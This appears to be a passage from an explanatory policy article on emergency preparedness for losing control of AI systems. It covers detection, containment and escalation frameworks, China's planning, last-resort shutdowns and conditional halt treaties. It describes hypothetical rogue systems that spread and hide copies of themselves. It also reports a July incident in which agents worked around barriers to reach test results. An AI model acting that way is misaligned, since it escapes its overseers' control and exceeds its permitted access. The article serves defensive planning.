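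They found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which signs would best warn of it. Detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, and outsiders have checked little of either. People can also modify open-source models without anyone monitoring the changes.

Deciding whether to declare an emergency is also difficult. Developers' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so officials would have to argue about whether they faced one while the threat grew. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

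They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. A system that started with 10 machines and doubled that number every 12 hours would have 40 after a day, 640 after three days and about 164,000 after a week. No real system has spread like this, and a large model could not run on most of the machines it reached. But the example shows why a shutdown order that would work at first might be nearly useless a week later.

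Earlier work found similar gaps in the American government. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI company whose worried employees do not know which official to contact. It recommends inspectors inside companies, a hotline staffed by specialists, a dedicated emergency unit, response plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. The heads of several companies also signed a voluntary accord with Trump that provides for internal and external auditors. Evaluators and auditors may notice a threat sooner, but a voluntary accord doesn't give anyone the power to order a shutdown.

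### Containment, removal of the threat and recovery

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out three steps that officials should take after losing control of an AI system. Containment cuts the system off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and power. Threat neutralisation then removes the system or makes it harmless. Finally, recovery repairs the damage, including any that the containment caused.

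The order matters because a contained system may still exist. It might have hidden copies of itself on consumer devices, ready to run again when the networks come back. Lifting containment too early would then restart the emergency. OpenAI made a smaller mistake of this kind when it resumed its evaluations in July, two days after taking the compromised server offline.

Gruetzemacher recommends different preparations for accidents and for systems that deliberately resist control, with both kinds of response graded by severity. In an accident, such as AI systems reacting to each other too quickly for people to follow, breaking the connection may be enough. He recommends safeguards that act automatically and are easy to reset, like the circuit breakers that halt trading when a stock market falls. A hostile system would adapt, so he recommends that officials escalate deliberately and keep each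 measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

| Class | Accident | Hostile system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks | Cutting networks, denying access to computing power |
| 2 | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production |

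He thinks governments could introduce the circuit breakers now with relatively little political difficulty, because stock markets, power grids and nuclear plants already use them. Escalation plans are politically difficult and need approval at the national security level. The AI Kill Switch Act suggests that even circuit breakers are not very easy to introduce. The bill resembles the emergency shutdowns in the table and had sponsors from both parties within days of a frightening incident, but four months later it had not left committee.

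Officials may also struggle to tell an accident from an attack. The July intrusion looks accidental because the agents were only trying to get test results, yet they worked around each barrier they met, as an adversary would. A breaker that reset itself quickly would have let them continue. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a limited "safe mode" until someone has verified that the threat is gone, which would help with both accidents and attacks. But his framework does not cover detection and verification, which are among the weakest areas RAND found.

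His rule for when to escalate should also change. He proposes using a class of containment once an incident's damage exceeds roughly the damage that the containment would do. If an incident had done 1 unit of damage, the total doubled every day, and containment would do 100 units, officials would wait until the seventh day, while the total rose from 8 on the third day to 128. Officials who expected that growth should compare the damage from containment with the damage still to come, and act earlier. They would sometimes be wrong, because an incident can also end without intervention.

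Gruetzemacher also proposes making containment less harmful by providing backup power and reserves of food and medicine. He expects leaders to authorise a shutdown more readily if they know that people will get through it. Under the cost-loss rule, halving the cost of activation halves the probability at which it becomes worthwhile. He considers such preparations politically easy compared with slowing AI development, but he also reports that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe, so the preparations may still be hard to fund.

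### Emergency planning in China

China has a general emergency system that could cover AI. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. A February 2025 national plan lists AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

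Zhang and colleagues propose adding frontier safety policies, which are sets of if-then commitments that regulators would make mandatory. These would belong mainly to the first two phases. They compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. It would shorten the time needed to recognise a threat and choose a response, but would do less to speed up a shutdown.

Much of this has yet to be put into practice. China's binding rules require security assessments before public release, but they mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. The emergency guidelines and the standards committee's wider safety framework are recommendations. A survey that Zhang and colleagues cite found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

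One case suggests that Chinese authorities can act quickly. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators soon moved to restrict it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. This was easier than shutting down a system that resists, because the regulators were telling organisations under state control to stop using a product. China has a general plan and experienced institutions but no binding trigger for responding to a loss of control. The American bill would supply a trigger and a legal power but includes little planning for what happens afterwards.

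### Last resorts

If a rogue AI system had spread around the world, an order to one company would not be enough to stop it. Gruetzemacher describes a RAND study by Michael Vermeer that examined more drastic options. Governments might shut down the internet, release another AI system to hunt the first, or set off a nuclear weapon at high altitude so that its electromagnetic pulse disabled electronics across a wide area.

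None of these is a finished safeguard that officials could switch on. Vermeer considers a complete shutdown of the global network particularly difficult, and a partial one would probably leave copies of the AI system running. The hunting system is hypothetical and might need as much freedom as the system it was chasing, which could make it a second threat.

Gruetzemacher warns that losing networks for days could cause severe shortages, because supply chains depend on them. A long loss of power could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He therefore reserves the widest shutdowns for situations in which humanity is about to lose control permanently, and would require very high confidence and the highest political authority.

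Officials are unlikely to be confident early on that a threat is real, and waiting makes their options worse. Suppose a threat would do 10,000 units of harm and a shutdown would do 1,000. If the shutdown would avert 60 per cent of the harm at the first sign of trouble, officials should use it once they are about 17 per cent sure that the threat is real. If the system spreads for a week and the shutdown would then avert only 20 per cent, they need to be 50 per cent sure. Their evidence improves during that week, but they also need to be more certain before acting. If the shutdown would avert less than 10 per cent, they should not use it even when they are certain.

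Leaders would probably demand more certainty than these calculations suggest they need. People would blame them for the deaths that a shutdown caused, and nobody could prove that the threat would have been worse. Other countries might refuse to take part, or treat interference with their networks as an attack. If a hostile system could predict this reluctance, the threat of a shutdown would do little to deter it until it had already done a great deal of damage.

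### Agreements meant to take effect later

Some proposals would prepare for a halt in AI development before the world needs one. Under a conditional AI safety treaty, states would commit now to stopping dangerous development if agreed warning signs appeared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers superintelligent AI extremely dangerous, wants governments to build the capacity to halt AI development even if they are not ready to use it. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to help build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" development. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies had signed it by early August 2026.

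| Proposal | What exists | What remains on paper | Delay it would shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | A proposal | Signatures, agreed triggers, inspections | Negotiating a halt during the emergency |
| MIRI's halt capacity | Partial chip tracking, some companies' own stop tools | A way to stop development across companies and borders | Carrying out a halt |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | The employees' signatures | The tools they ask for | Building those tools after an alarm |

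Governments that doubt the danger can sign the treaty as readily as those that fear it, which is also the appeal of companies' if-then commitments. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, raises the common American objection that China would overtake the United States during a moratorium, but under a treaty China would have to stop too.

A treaty negotiated in advance to halt AI development works only if each side can check that the other has stopped. Its trigger would also have to be hard to dispute, because the country in the lead would have the most to lose by accepting that the warning signs had appeared. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and a leader who believes this could always find a reason to wait for clearer evidence. If each government could interpret the trigger for itself, the treaty might save years of negotiation and still fail to produce a timely halt.

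MIRI's proposal addresses a different part of the delay, the time governments would need to find and start monitoring chips and data centres after agreeing to a halt. Building the means in advance could cut that time from years to days. It would also give whoever controlled the system a great deal of power over the technology, a danger that critics of Bostrom's standby surveillance would recognise.

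The letter is the least specific of the three. Its signatures make it harder to dismiss the demand as an outsider's misunderstanding of the technology, though they do not shorten any delay by themselves. They might also make a future order easier to carry out, because many of the people who would have to stop the work have said publicly that they want to be able to stop it.

Others want to act now rather than hold a halt in reserve. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and the campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development immediately. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. An immediate halt needs no trigger, so it does not depend on anyone noticing a threat in time. But society would lose the benefits of further development from the first day, even if the danger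 proved distant or imaginary. Governments would also have to build the tracking and inspection systems needed to enforce it.
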